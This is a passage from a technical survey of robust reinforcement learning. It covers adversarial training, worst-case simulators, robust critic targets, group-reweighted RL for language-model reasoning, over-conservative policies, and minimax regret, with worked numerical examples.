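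The adversary sometimes learned to apply unexpected forces. When a cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushed it in the direction of travel. A push in the opposite direction would have done less harm, because the policy could then slow the cart to steady the pole.

The 2017 experiments on robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) covered five MuJoCo tasks with 50 training runs each. The baseline used the same learning algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), without an adversary. Without any disturbance, RARL's best policy scored higher than the baseline's on HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418), and slightly lower on Swimmer (354 against 358) and Hopper (3,590 against 3,614). Pinto and coauthors also trained both methods at the standard mass and friction and tested them at other values, where RARL kept more of its return.

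Pinto and coauthors did not compare RARL with domain randomization. The baseline was trained with only one mass and one coefficient of friction, so the tests show that RARL is better than training without variation. To measure robustness to effects that a simulator leaves out, they also trained an adversary against each finished policy, and RARL's policies again did better than the baseline's. This test is useful, but the return against any one adversary is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, because a stronger adversary might exist.

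Zhang and colleagues had shown that alternating updates can destabilize even linear systems, and later researchers concentrated on the training process. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) adds a bonus for randomness to both players' objectives. An adversary that acts purely at random leaves the policy with an ordinary maximization problem, which is easier to solve but produces a less robust policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) replaces the simultaneous game with one in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still lists instability, poor convergence and the lack of an explicit treatment of risk among RARL's limitations.

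The designer also has to choose how strong the adversary is. Pinto and coauthors acknowledge that an unreasonably strong adversary can always make the policy fail. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that earlier methods assume a well-tuned uncertainty set, and proposes a method for cases where the adversary could choose unrealistically hard conditions.

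Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary act through the robot's own controls. In their probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the policy's with probability $\alpha$. Let $q(s,a)$ be the expected payoff of action $a$ in state $s$. The robust value then satisfies

$$v(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a q(s,a)+\alpha\min_a q(s,a)$$

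The minimum is over actions instead of distributions, and a critic can estimate an action's value from single samples. Suppose the best action on a path beside a cliff is worth 10 and the worst is worth −50, while on a path further away the best is worth 8 and the worst 0. With a weight of $\alpha=0.1$ on the worst action, the cliff path is worth 4 and the other 7.2, so the policy chooses the path further from the cliff.

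Tessler and colleagues proved that this version is a robust MDP with a convex rectangular set. Every model in the set is within total variation distance $\alpha$ of the nominal model, because the adversary controls only a fraction $\alpha$ of the actions. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) also notes the close relation to total variation sets. The action-robust set is smaller than the corresponding total variation set, since the adversary can cause only effects that some available action could cause.

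In a second version, the robot executes the blend $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$ of the policy's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$, and the best policy may have to randomize. Tessler and colleagues liken the first version to a sudden push and the second to a constant force, such as extra weight.

They tuned both versions on the hopper, with values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2, and tested the policies at masses not used in training. The probabilistic version did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. With the settings chosen on the hopper, both versions beat the ordinary actor-critic baseline, DDPG, on most other MuJoCo tasks, even without disturbances. The probabilistic version did worse than the baseline at balancing a pendulum, possibly because the adversary was too strong. This work did not include a comparison with domain randomization either.

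In the probabilistic version, the policy received ten updates for every update of the adversary, so the adversary was probably not close to optimal. In theory, it makes no difference which player optimizes fully against the other, but performance fell when Tessler and colleagues gave the adversary more updates than the policy. The policy also received fewer updates in that test, so the stronger adversary may not be the only cause.

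### Training on the worst simulators

A designer who can change the simulator's parameters doesn't need a network to invent disturbances. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, start with a probability distribution over parameters such as mass and friction, and maximize CVaR at level $\varepsilon$ across them. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw $N$ simulators from the distribution and run the policy once in each.
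2. Find the return that separates the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of the runs from the rest.
3. Update the policy using only those worst runs.

The method is equivalent to domain randomization when $\varepsilon=1$ and discards nine runs in ten when $\varepsilon=0.1$. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that learning was unstable if $\varepsilon$ was small from the beginning, so they trained with $\varepsilon=1$ for a few rounds before lowering it.

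The procedure doesn't quite match the objective. Because the policy runs only once in each simulator, the procedure selects runs with bad luck as well as runs in bad conditions. On the icy road, half of fast trips return 100 and half return −60. The procedure would tend to keep the trips that return −60, although the objective uses the mean return of 20. The mismatch is small in simulators with little randomness.

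In the main example, the hopper's torso mass followed a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained three TRPO policies at fixed masses of 3, 6 and 9. With these policies, the hopper fell over when its mass differed even slightly from the training mass, while the EPOpt policy with $\varepsilon=0.1$ performed well over the whole range tested and lost almost no return. This comparison shows the benefit of varying the mass, which domain randomization also does, but it does not isolate the effect of concentrating on the worst tenth.

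EPOpt's implicit adversary can only select from the simulators it has drawn. A mass more than three standard deviations from the mean occurs about once in 370 draws, so with 100 simulators per round, about three rounds in four would contain none. In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) search for the worst parameters directly. Their method, M2TD3, trains a critic $Q(s,a,\omega)$ that takes the simulator's parameters $\omega$ as an extra input. The critic's gradient then shows which change in $\omega$ would hurt the policy most.

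Training against a single estimate of the worst parameters can produce a policy that isn't robust. Suppose a controller tuned for a mass of $\theta$ earns $-(\theta-\omega)^2$ when the true mass is $\omega$, with both scaled to range from −1 to 1. The best choice is $\theta=0$, which guarantees a reward of at least −1. If the adversary starts at $\omega=0.5$, above $\theta$, gradient steps move it away from the controller until it reaches 1, while the controller moves towards it. Both end up at 1, where the gradient is zero. The policy earns the maximum reward of 0 there, but it would earn −4 at $\omega=-1$.

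M2TD3 therefore maintains several candidates $\hat\omega_1,\dots,\hat\omega_K$. With $J(\theta,\hat\omega_k)$ as the critic's estimate of the return and $k$ as the index of the currently worst candidate, the updates are

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\lambda_\theta\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\hat\omega_k),\qquad \hat\omega_k\leftarrow\hat\omega_k-\lambda_\omega\nabla_{\hat\omega_k}J(\theta,\hat\omega_k)$$

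In the example, candidates at −1 and 1 would keep pulling the controller back towards 0. If a candidate comes too close to another or is rarely the worst, the algorithm replaces it with a random one.

Tanabe and colleagues report that their method's worst-case returns match or exceed those of several baselines on 19 MuJoCo tasks. Domain randomization sometimes had a better worst case, which is surprising because their method is designed to optimize worst-case return. One possible reason is that the critic must be accurate for all parameters before it can be used to find the worst ones, and wide random sampling helps with that. When there are few parameters, a designer can check the adversary by brute force. Three parameters with ten values each give 1,000 simulators to test, but no such grid exists for a network that can apply a different force in every state.

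Both methods assume a static adversary, because the parameters stay fixed for an episode. A single mass affects the dynamics in every state, so the uncertainty set is generally not rectangular. This causes no error, because neither method uses the robust Bellman equation. However, both methods train policies that take only the current state as input. These policies cannot infer the mass from earlier steps in the episode, so they lose the advantage that memory gave in the coin-toss example.

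### Robust targets for a critic

Another approach keeps the robust Bellman equation and changes the critic's training target. If several simulators can start from the same state, the learner can try the chosen action in each and use the lowest estimated value. A robust version of the actor-critic algorithm MPO does this. Its uncertainty set is sa-rectangular and contains only the simulators' transition models.

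With a single simulator, the learner needs a formula that turns one next state $s'$ into an unbiased target. Suppose the adversary may replace a fraction $\rho$ of the next-state distribution with anything it likes, and the worst state has a value of zero. The target is then

$$r+\gamma(1-\rho)\,v(s')$$

This is ordinary learning with a smaller discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.05$, a reward 20 steps ahead has a weight of 0.29 instead of 0.82. A policy trained this way may therefore differ from an ordinary one mainly in being more short-sighted.

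For a total variation set under the same assumption, the dual formula gives the target

$$r+\gamma\big[\min(v(s'),\eta)-\rho\,\eta\big]$$

where $\eta$ is a number that the learner chooses for each state and action to make the average target as high as possible. In the risky-action example, with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 and a radius of 0.2, the best choice is $\eta=10$. The three payoffs then count as 8, 3 and −2, which average to the correct worst-case value of 5.5. A separate network can learn $\eta$ from the same data. If the value estimates are correct but $\eta$ is wrong, the target is too low on average, so this kind of error makes the policy more cautious.

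*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) applies both targets to teams of agents. Each agent acts on its own observations, but all share one reward. Value factorization expresses the team's value as a combination of one value per agent, such as a sum, so that the team does best when each agent maximizes its own value.

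This fails if every agent plans for its own worst case. Suppose a heating agent's first action adds 4 to the team's value in a cold climate and 1 in a warm one, while its second action adds 3 and 2. Another agent adds 0 in the cold climate and 10 in the warm one. The cold climate is always worse for the team, so the heating agent should take the first action, which guarantees the team 4. But the heating agent's own worst case is the warm climate, so it would choose the second action, which guarantees the team only 3. Qu and colleagues therefore compute every agent's part of the value under the same model, the one that is worst for the team when it takes its best joint action. They prove that the agents' separate choices then match the team's robust choice.

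Controllers for heating and ventilation were trained on one simulated building environment and tested in others. The table shows normalized returns, averaged over five training runs, for three ways of splitting the team's value among its agents (VDN, QMIX and QTRAN). GroupDR is an earlier robust method that trains on several environments.

| Test and method | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
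| New season: ordinary | 0.877 | 0.895 | 0.816 |
| New season: GroupDR | 0.624 | 0.499 | 0.508 |
| New season: total variation | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.861 |
| New climate and season: ordinary | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| New climate and season: GroupDR | 0.624 | 0.383 | 0.520 |
| New climate and season: total variation | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |

The robust method has the highest average in every column. Its advantage over ordinary training is clear for VDN under the larger change, but for QMIX the gap of 0.042 is smaller than either method's standard error. VDN's lead of 0.003 over GroupDR is negligible. Qu and colleagues chose the radius by testing on two other environments, which gave their method information that ordinary training did not use. They did not compare their method with plain domain randomization.

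They also tested their methods in the strategy game StarCraft II with noise added to the enemies' observed positions. As the radius of the uncertainty set grew, the win rate rose and then fell. The robust value is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the team's true value if the test environment lies within the uncertainty set, but this guarantee assumes exact values, which a trained network does not provide.

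*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found significant deficiencies in both standard and robust deep reinforcement learning algorithms on a common benchmark.

### Regularization that equals robustness

Regularization adds a penalty to the training objective, usually to keep a policy from becoming too extreme. Some penalties are worst cases in disguise. Suppose an adversary may change the rewards of the actions in a state by amounts $\Delta(a)$ whose squares add up to at most $\beta^2$. Its best choice lowers the average reward by

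$$\beta\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_a\pi(a|s)^2}$$

so a planner can subtract this penalty and omit the adversary. With $\beta=1$ and two equally good actions, always taking the first costs 1, while tossing a coin between them costs about 0.71. As in the earlier shared-budget example, mixing protects the agent because the adversary must divide its effort.

The same calculation for transition errors gives a penalty that also grows with the size of the value function. A planner that uses both penalties solves a twice-regularized MDP, which is the basis of Derman and coauthors' fast planning method. The transition formula is exact only if the adversary may choose transition vectors that aren't valid probability distributions, as this method allows.

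Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a popular way to train deep policies, rewards randomness. In each state it adds $\tau H(\pi_s)$ to the reward, where $H(\pi_s)=-\sum_a\pi(a|s)\ln\pi(a|s)$ is the policy's entropy. With $A$ actions, this bonus also corresponds to a set of possible rewards:

$$\min_\Delta\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Delta(a)=\tau H(\pi_s)-\tau\ln A\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1A\sum_a e^{-\Delta(a)/\tau}\le1$$

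The term $\tau\ln A$ is the same for every policy if all states have $A$ actions and episodes have a fixed length, so it does not affect which policy is best. With two actions and $\tau=1$, a policy that always takes the same action can lose up to 0.69 per step, while one that chooses uniformly at random loses nothing. The uncertainty set covers only rewards, so this equality alone gives no guarantee against a change in mass or friction.

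An experiment by Tessler and colleagues supports a link between the two ideas in deep networks. They let the adversary influence the learning updates but not the actions taken in the simulator. The version that blends the two players' actions kept nearly all of its improvement, so the improvement came mostly from the changed objective. The probabilistic version improved only when the adversary also acted in the simulator. Part of its benefit may be better exploration, because it beat the baseline even without the random noise that such algorithms normally need to explore.

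### Reweighting groups of prompts for language models

Language models also learn to solve mathematical problems by reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt, writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gets a reward if the answer is correct. The transition probabilities are known, because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. But the designer may be uncertain about which prompts matter, and an adversary can represent this uncertainty by giving some groups of prompts more weight. In a contextual MDP, this corresponds to changing the distribution over contexts.

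Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, use the objective

$$\min_\theta\max_q\sum_b q_b\,L_b(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L_b$ is the average loss on group $b$, and $q_b$ is the weight that the adversary gives the group. The uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups, but the adversary cannot change the prompts' frequencies within a group. Panaganti and colleagues group prompts by how often the model has recently solved them within eight attempts, so prompts change group as the model improves.

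The adversary keeps a running average $S_b$ of each group's loss and weights the group in proportion to $e^{\eta S_b}$. This approximates the largest group loss, $\max_b L_b$, by $\frac1\eta\ln\sum_b e^{\eta L_b}$, which exceeds it by at most $\ln B/\eta$ for $B$ groups. Training then multiplies each prompt's updates by its group's weight, up to a cap.

A strict worst-case objective might concentrate on prompts that the model cannot solve, as maximin did with the blocked road. The underlying algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), limits this problem. It samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the prompt's average. If every answer is wrong, none scores above average, so the reward does not affect the update, however large the group's weight.

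GRPO's loss is a poor measure of difficulty because GRPO standardizes the rewards for each prompt, so they average zero on easy and hard prompts alike. By the published formula, the loss on newly sampled answers therefore contains only a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The loss reflects other differences as updates change the model, but the group with the highest loss need not be the one with the lowest success rate.

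Panaganti and colleagues trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 14,100 problems. Their baseline was GRPO with equal weight on all prompts, the counterpart of domain randomization. The share of test problems that a model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for the smallest model, 56.3% to 63.7% for the middle one and 62.0% to 67.6% for the largest. These figures measure average performance, and they may overstate the gains because they come from each run's best checkpoint. A smaller test on the MATH benchmark measured accuracy on the worst group, which rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. A simpler version that used fixed classes of problems as groups reached 37.7%.

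A separate method in the same work does not change the weights but varies how many answers the model samples for each group, keeping the average at four per prompt. Panaganti and colleagues motivate it with a rule that minimizes noise in the updates by sampling in proportion to the square root of a group's variance, so a group with four times the variance gets twice as many answers. This method reached 56.1%, 62.3% and 67.8%, about the same as reweighting. Much of the gain in average performance may therefore come from focusing training on prompts the model can still learn from, which does not require a worst-case objective.

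## Why worst-case policies become too cautious

A policy is over-conservative if it loses return in plausible environments and gains it only in implausible ones. A lower return under the nominal model does not prove over-conservatism, because all protection sacrifices some return there. Carrying a spare tyre can be sensible even though it adds weight on trips without a puncture, because punctures are plausible.

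Suppose a robot must cross a corridor in ten steps, and a slip at any step ends the attempt. The nominal slip probability is 0.05 per step, and the data allow values up to 0.15. The robot can also take a detour that succeeds with probability 0.40 under every model.

| Steps that may deviate | Worst-case success in the corridor | Better route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nominal model) | $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$ | Corridor |
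| 2 | $0.95^8\times0.85^2\approx0.48$ | Corridor |
| 3 | 0.43 | Corridor |
| 4 | 0.38 | Detour |
| 10 (rectangular set) | $0.85^{10}\approx0.20$ | Detour |

Under a rectangular uncertainty set, the adversary raises the slip probability to 0.15 at every step, so the robust planner takes the detour. The detour lowers the chance of success by 0.20 if the nominal model is right and raises it by 0.20 if the slip probability is 0.15 at all ten steps.

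Whether this is over-conservative depends on why steps deviate. If each step deviates independently with probability 0.1, four or more deviate together in about 1.3% of cases, and all ten in one case in ten billion, so the detour is almost always a waste. But if a leaking roof wets the whole floor on one day in ten, all ten steps are at their worst on those days, and a designer who wants the best possible guarantee for them should choose the detour.

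### Four causes

In the corridor with independent deviations, rectangularity causes the over-conservatism because it allows every step to take its worst value at once, an implausible combination even though each value is plausible on its own. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, a 2012 paper discussed below, makes this objection to sets that treat states separately. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) says researchers proposed s-rectangular sets and factor models as alternatives to sa-rectangular sets because of over-conservatism.

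The set can also be too large in each state. If it capped the slip probability at 0.087, the corridor would beat the detour even if all ten steps had that probability. Sets built from confidence regions are often larger than their guarantee requires, and value-aware sets can be somewhat smaller. Shrinking the set only to get a bolder policy lowers the probability that it contains the true model.

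A single environment in which no policy can do well can determine the worst-case objective, as the blocked road did in the delivery example. Suppose the corridor and the detour end at the same door, which may be locked. Both routes then have a worst-case success probability of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. To break such ties, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, propose looking among the policies with the best worst-case return for one that also achieves a maximal return when the transitions are not fully adversarial. This does not lower the worst-case return, but it helps only if there is a tie. If the robot earned 0.01 for staying at the start, staying would be the only maximin policy. Under minimax regret, the robot would set out, because staying forfeits far more when the door is open than setting out does when it is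 locked.

Finally, the adversary may react at every step. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pendulum whose mass and rod length are uncertain. Under rectangularity, the adversary can pick a new mass and length at each step, regardless of the previous ones. No real pendulum changes like this, although its rod may slowly wear or stretch.

### A budget for deviations

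Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, let the adversary deviate from the nominal model at most $D$ times. Setting $D=0$ gives ordinary planning, and setting $D$ high enough to cover every state gives the uncoupled robust problem.

If states deviate independently, the designer can derive the budget from the expected number of deviations $\mu$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the actual number is at most

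$$\mu+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{3}\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18\,\mu}{\ln(1/\delta)}}\right)$$

For the corridor with $\mu=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 4.6, so the budget is four and the robot takes the detour. The exact binomial calculation gives a budget of three, and the robot takes the corridor. The formula is less conservative for large problems. With 1,000 states that each deviate with probability 0.1, it gives a budget of 125, only 25% more than the expected 100 deviations.

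The difficulty of planning with a budget depends on when the adversary must commit. If it fixes the deviating states in advance and the agent cannot observe them, finding the best policy is NP-hard, even when each state's uncertainty set is a line segment. The problem becomes tractable if only the rewards are uncertain. It is also tractable if the adversary decides as the run unfolds and the agent learns after each step whether a deviation occurred. The planner then adds the remaining budget $d$ to the state:

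$$v_t(s,d)=\max_a\,\min\Big\{q_t(s,a,d;\hat T),\;\min_{T_s\in\mathcal U_s}q_t(s,a,d-1;T_s)\Big\}$$

Here $q_t$ is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state under the given model. The adversary either follows the nominal model $\hat T$ and keeps its budget, or deviates and uses one unit of it. When $d=0$, only the nominal term remains. Computation time grows in proportion to $D$.

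Grand-Clément emphasises that the method also requires more information than an ordinary robust MDP. An agent normally sees the next state, not the distribution that produced it. Mannor and colleagues argue, however, that some deviations are visible, such as a storm on a helicopter's route or a market crash.

A budget can also make the agent take more risk after something goes wrong. Suppose the adversary has a budget of two deviations, a warning light reveals each one, and halfway along the corridor there is an exit from which the robot succeeds with probability 0.65. If no step has deviated yet, the remaining five steps have a worst-case success probability of 0.62, so the robot leaves. If one has deviated, the adversary has only one deviation left, so the probability rises to 0.69 and the robot stays. If a leaking roof causes the deviations, this is the wrong reaction, because one wet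 step suggests that the next will be wet too.

Mannor and colleagues tested the adaptive method on a shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. The shop holds up to 20 items, buys them at 5 and sells them at 50, and pays a penalty for unmet demand. The number of customers follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10 on ordinary days, while 20 arrive at once on rush days. A planner with a budget of 100 prepares for a rush every day. This is expensive because holding costs rise with the square of the stock, from 200 a day for 10 items to 800 for 20.

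The simulation covered three rush probabilities, with 100,000 runs. With a budget close to the expected number of rushes, the policy performed about as well as an optimal policy that knew the rush probability. The nominal policy and the fully conservative one both did worse. This comparison uses average returns, so it does not measure how the budget affects worst-case return. The simulated rushes were independent, as the method's probabilistic guarantee assumes.

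### Linking states through common factors

*Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) links states through the factor model introduced in the section on rectangularity. The model suits the paper's healthcare example because the same genetic and physiological factors affect a patient in every state of health.

Linking the corridor's ten steps does not help if they all share one unknown slip probability between 0.05 and 0.15. The adversary sets it to 0.15, which is the worst value for every step, and the probability of success is again 0.20. For the same reason, as explained earlier, a factor model is no less cautious than its rectangular extension when rewards do not depend on the next state.

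Goyal and Grand-Clement compared factor sets with s-rectangular sets in two numerical studies. In the first, the owner of a machine with eight stages of deterioration and two repair states chooses whether to repair it. In the second, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose for a patient, who is either in one of five states of health or dead. Higher doses earn less reward while the patient lives. The factor sets used 12 factors for the machine and 8 for the patient, plus a fixed factor for death.

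In both studies, $\tau$ limits the change in any single probability. The table shows the results at $\tau=0.09$, the largest value tested, with returns scaled so that the nominal policy earns 100 under the nominal model. The middle columns compare each robust policy with the nominal policy, using the robust policy's own uncertainty set for the worst case.

| Problem and set | Nominal return lost | Worst-case return gained | Worst-case return of the robust policy |
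|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, factor | 0 | 0 | 90.04 |
| Machine, s-rectangular | 2.19 | 1.16 | 86.62 |
| Patient, factor | 7.08 | 0.93 | 36.56 |
| Patient, s-rectangular | 10.44 | 7.18 | 38.69 |

For the machine, the factor set left the nominal policy unchanged, while the s-rectangular policy lost almost twice as much nominal return as it gained in the worst case. For the patient, the factor policy kept more nominal return, but its worst-case gain was tiny. At $\tau=0.07$, it lost the same 7.08 in nominal return and gained only 0.55 in the worst case.

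Goyal and Grand-Clement interpret the results as evidence that factor sets are less conservative, but a smaller rectangular set might have had the same effect. Rewards in both studies depend only on the state and action, so the difference must come from how much the sets allow each action's probabilities to change, not from linking states. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the factor set limits the L1 change for any action to $\sqrt S\,\tau$. The s-rectangular set gives each state a budget of $\sqrt{SA}\,\tau$ shared across its actions, and the adversary can concentrate it on the action that a deterministic policy takes. That budget is larger than the factor set's limit by 41% for the machine and 73% for the patient.

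Uncertainty sets with more general links between states can make the worst case milder, but planning with them is usually NP-hard. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes how narrower non-rectangular sets are less conservative but weaken the learning algorithm's performance guarantee.

### Limiting how fast conditions change

Zouitine and colleagues keep the full range of parameters but limit the change from one step to the next. If $\psi_t$ is the vector of parameters, such as mass and length, the adversary must satisfy

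$$\lVert\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\rVert\le L$$

Suppose a robot chooses how far to lean against a wind that ranges from −1 to 1, and its penalty is the squared difference between the lean and the wind. If the wind can change freely after the robot commits, the best worst-case choice is a lean of 0, with a penalty of up to 1 per step. If the wind changes by at most 0.1 per step and the robot can observe its last value, matching that value keeps the penalty to at most 0.01 per step. The limit does not help a robot that cannot measure or infer the wind, because a steady wind of 1 or −1 is still possible and gives a lean of 0 a penalty of 1 per step.

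The remedy therefore depends on what the agent can observe. Zouitine and colleagues tested three versions by adding the limit to RARL and M2TD3, two deep learning methods from the previous section. One policy receives the true parameters, another receives the previous state and action as clues, and the third receives only the current state. They prove that robust value iteration converges when the agent observes the parameters. Otherwise, convergence is not guaranteed, and there may be no optimal policy that depends only on the current state. In MuJoCo tests, they report better performance than earlier robust methods when parameters changed slowly, and that the policies remained robust when parameters stayed fixed.

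### Weighing nominal against worst-case return

A designer can also leave the set alone and give the worst case less weight:

$$\max_\pi\;(1-\lambda)\,J(\pi,\hat T)+\lambda\min_{T\in\mathcal U}J(\pi,T)$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary planning, and $\lambda=1$ gives the robust objective. Xu and Mannor studied this trade-off in 2006. Soft-robust objectives have a similar purpose but use a distribution over models.

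In the corridor with the rectangular set, the planner takes the detour only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.49. For each robust policy in the numerical studies, the break-even weight is likewise the nominal loss divided by the sum of that loss and the worst-case gain. For the s-rectangular policies at $\tau=0.09$, it is 0.65 for the machine and 0.59 for the patient. A designer should prefer the patient's factor policy to the nominal policy only if they put a weight of more than 0.88 on the worst case.

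Under the mixed objective, the policy no longer has the best possible guarantee. The planner must also track two values for each state, one under the nominal model and one under the worst case, which a single Bellman equation cannot do. Finally, the designer has to choose $\lambda$, and the data do not determine how much nominal return to give up for a given amount of protection.

### When caution is worth its price

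A designer who asks for worst-case protection may have good reason to accept some nominal loss, though critics sometimes treat any such loss as a defect. In some problems, the loss is very small. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2022) gives an example in which the nominally optimal action does much worse after a small change in the transitions, while another action is almost optimal before the change and optimal after it. Similarly, if the detour succeeded with probability 0.59 instead of 0.40, taking it would lose less than 0.01 under the nominal model and gain 0.39 in the rectangular worst case.

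Ignoring the worst case can also greatly reduce worst-case return. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves that, for some problems with only two possible models, the nominal policy's worst-case return is lower than the robust policy's by an amount that grows like $1/(1-\gamma)$. Returns themselves grow at that rate, so the nominal policy can be about as bad as an arbitrary one. Both results come from constructed examples and don't show how often such losses occur in practice.

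Experiments also offer some support. In the obstacle-avoidance test described earlier, a risk-averse policy failed far less often when obstacles moved, at only slightly higher cost. Goyal and Grand-Clement also say that robustness improved both worst-case and empirical performance in their two examples, with reasonable nominal returns. Their data support a narrower claim. When they drew 10,000 random transition models around the nominal one, the factor policy had a higher average return than the s-rectangular policy in every test. For the patient at $\tau=0.09$, with all transition probabilities varying independently, the averages were 73.77 and 64.94. But for the machine, the factor policy was the nominal policy, so the nominal policy beat the s-rectangular one. For the patient at $\tau=0.07$ and $0.09$, they do not report the nominal policy's average, so we can't tell whether robustness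 helped there.

A designer can tell useful caution from waste by running the robust and nominal policies on the same models, based on evidence that was not used to build the uncertainty set. A worst-case gain measured only within that set is weak evidence that the caution is useful, because the models that produce the gain may never occur. Inspecting the worst-case model also helps. If it requires a pendulum to change length at every step, protecting against it is probably wasteful.

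Records of how deviations occur together are especially valuable. In the corridor, each of the ten steps deviates a tenth of the time whether the deviations are independent or caused by a leaking roof, so separate slip rates cannot distinguish the two cases. Comparing the steps on the same days can. If several steps are often slippery together, the detour offers real protection on those days, and a budget of two deviations would be too optimistic.

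## Minimax regret as an objective

In the road example, cautious driving was the maximin policy because of a blocked road on which no policy could earn more than 5. Such an environment has little influence under minimax regret, which compares a policy's performance with the best possible performance in that environment.

### The regret of a fixed policy

The minimax regret objective is to minimize a policy's largest regret, $R(\pi)=\max_{c\in C}[J^*(c)-J(\pi,c)]$, where $J^*(c)$ is the best expected return achievable in context $c$. A policy's regret in a context cannot exceed the difference between the best and worst returns available there. On the blocked road, all returns lie between 0 and 5, so regret there is at most 5, which is too small to affect the choice of policy.

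An environment with a low best return can still matter if some policies do much worse than others in it. If driving fast or carefully into the blockage returned −1,000, both policies would have a regret of 1,005, and the minimax-regret policy would be cautious driving.

In online learning, "regret" usually means cumulative regret, the sum of an agent's shortfalls so far as it changes its policy from episode to episode in one unknown environment. Russel quotes a bound for one such algorithm, UCRL2, that grows roughly with the square root of the training time, so the average shortfall tends to zero. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) distinguishes this from minimax regret, which concerns a fixed policy in a single episode. On a normal road, the careful policy's regret stays at 20 per trip, or 2,000 over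 a hundred trips.

### When success is possible

Dennis and colleagues prove a stronger result for tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. Suppose every achievable return lies either in a success range, from $S_{\min}$ to $S_{\max}$, or in a lower failure range, from $F_{\min}$ to $F_{\max}$. Let $g=S_{\min}-F_{\max}$ be the gap between them. The theorem has two further premises:

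- Both ranges are narrower than the gap, so $S_{\max}-S_{\min}<g$ and $F_{\max}-F_{\min}<g$.
- Some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible.

Every minimax-regret policy then also succeeds wherever success is possible.

The proof uses the policy from the second premise. Where success is possible, both this policy and the best one succeed, so its regret is at most $S_{\max}-S_{\min}$. Otherwise both fail, and its regret is at most $F_{\max}-F_{\min}$. Its largest regret is therefore below $g$. A policy that fails where it could have succeeded earns at most $F_{\max}$ there, while the best policy earns at least $S_{\min}$, so its regret is at least $g$ and it cannot be a minimax-regret policy.

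Maximin lacks this property. In one of Dennis and colleagues' examples, returns from 75 to 100 count as success and returns from −1 to 0 as failure. Policy A earns 0 in each of two environments, and policy B earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximin picks A, which never succeeds, because its worst return is 0 and B's is −1. A's largest regret is 100, compared with 1 for B.

Maximizing average return can also favor a policy that fails completely in one environment. Suppose there are five environments and a generalist policy that earns 75 in all of them. Five specialists each earn 100 in four environments and 0 in the remaining one, which is different for each specialist. With equal weights, every specialist averages 80 and beats the generalist. Other weights don't help, because the mean of the specialists' averages is always 80, so at least one of them averages 80 or more. The generalist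 is the minimax regret choice because its largest regret is 25, while each specialist's is 100.

This example also shows a limit of the theorem. Picking a specialist at random gives an expected return of 80 in every environment, so the largest regret is only 20, but the agent fails in a fifth of its runs. The theorem does not apply to this case because its premises exclude such mixtures in general. For example, a coin toss between two specialists has an expected return of 50 in two of the environments, which counts as neither a success nor a failure.

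The premise about the ranges often fails as well. In the mazes from Dennis and colleagues' experiments, an agent that reaches the goal earns $1-0.9\,M/T$, where $M$ is the number of steps it took and $T$ the maximum. Success therefore earns between 0.1 and almost 1, a range far wider than the gap of 0.1 between failure and the slowest success. Suppose the best achievable returns are 0.95 in an easy maze and 0.2 in a hard one. A policy that earns 0.6 in the easy maze and 0.2 in the hard one solves both, but its largest regret is 0.35. A policy that earns 0.9 in the easy maze and fails in the hard one has a largest regret of 0.2, so it ranks higher under minimax regret.

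### Dependence on policies that nobody chooses

Suppose the delivery firm finds a fourth policy, which returns 160 on a normal road and 0 on the other two. The best achievable return on a normal road rises from 100 to 160, so every other policy's regret there rises by 60.

| Policy | Regret, normal | Regret, icy | Regret, blocked | Largest, before | Largest, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60 | 50 | 5 | 50 | 60 |
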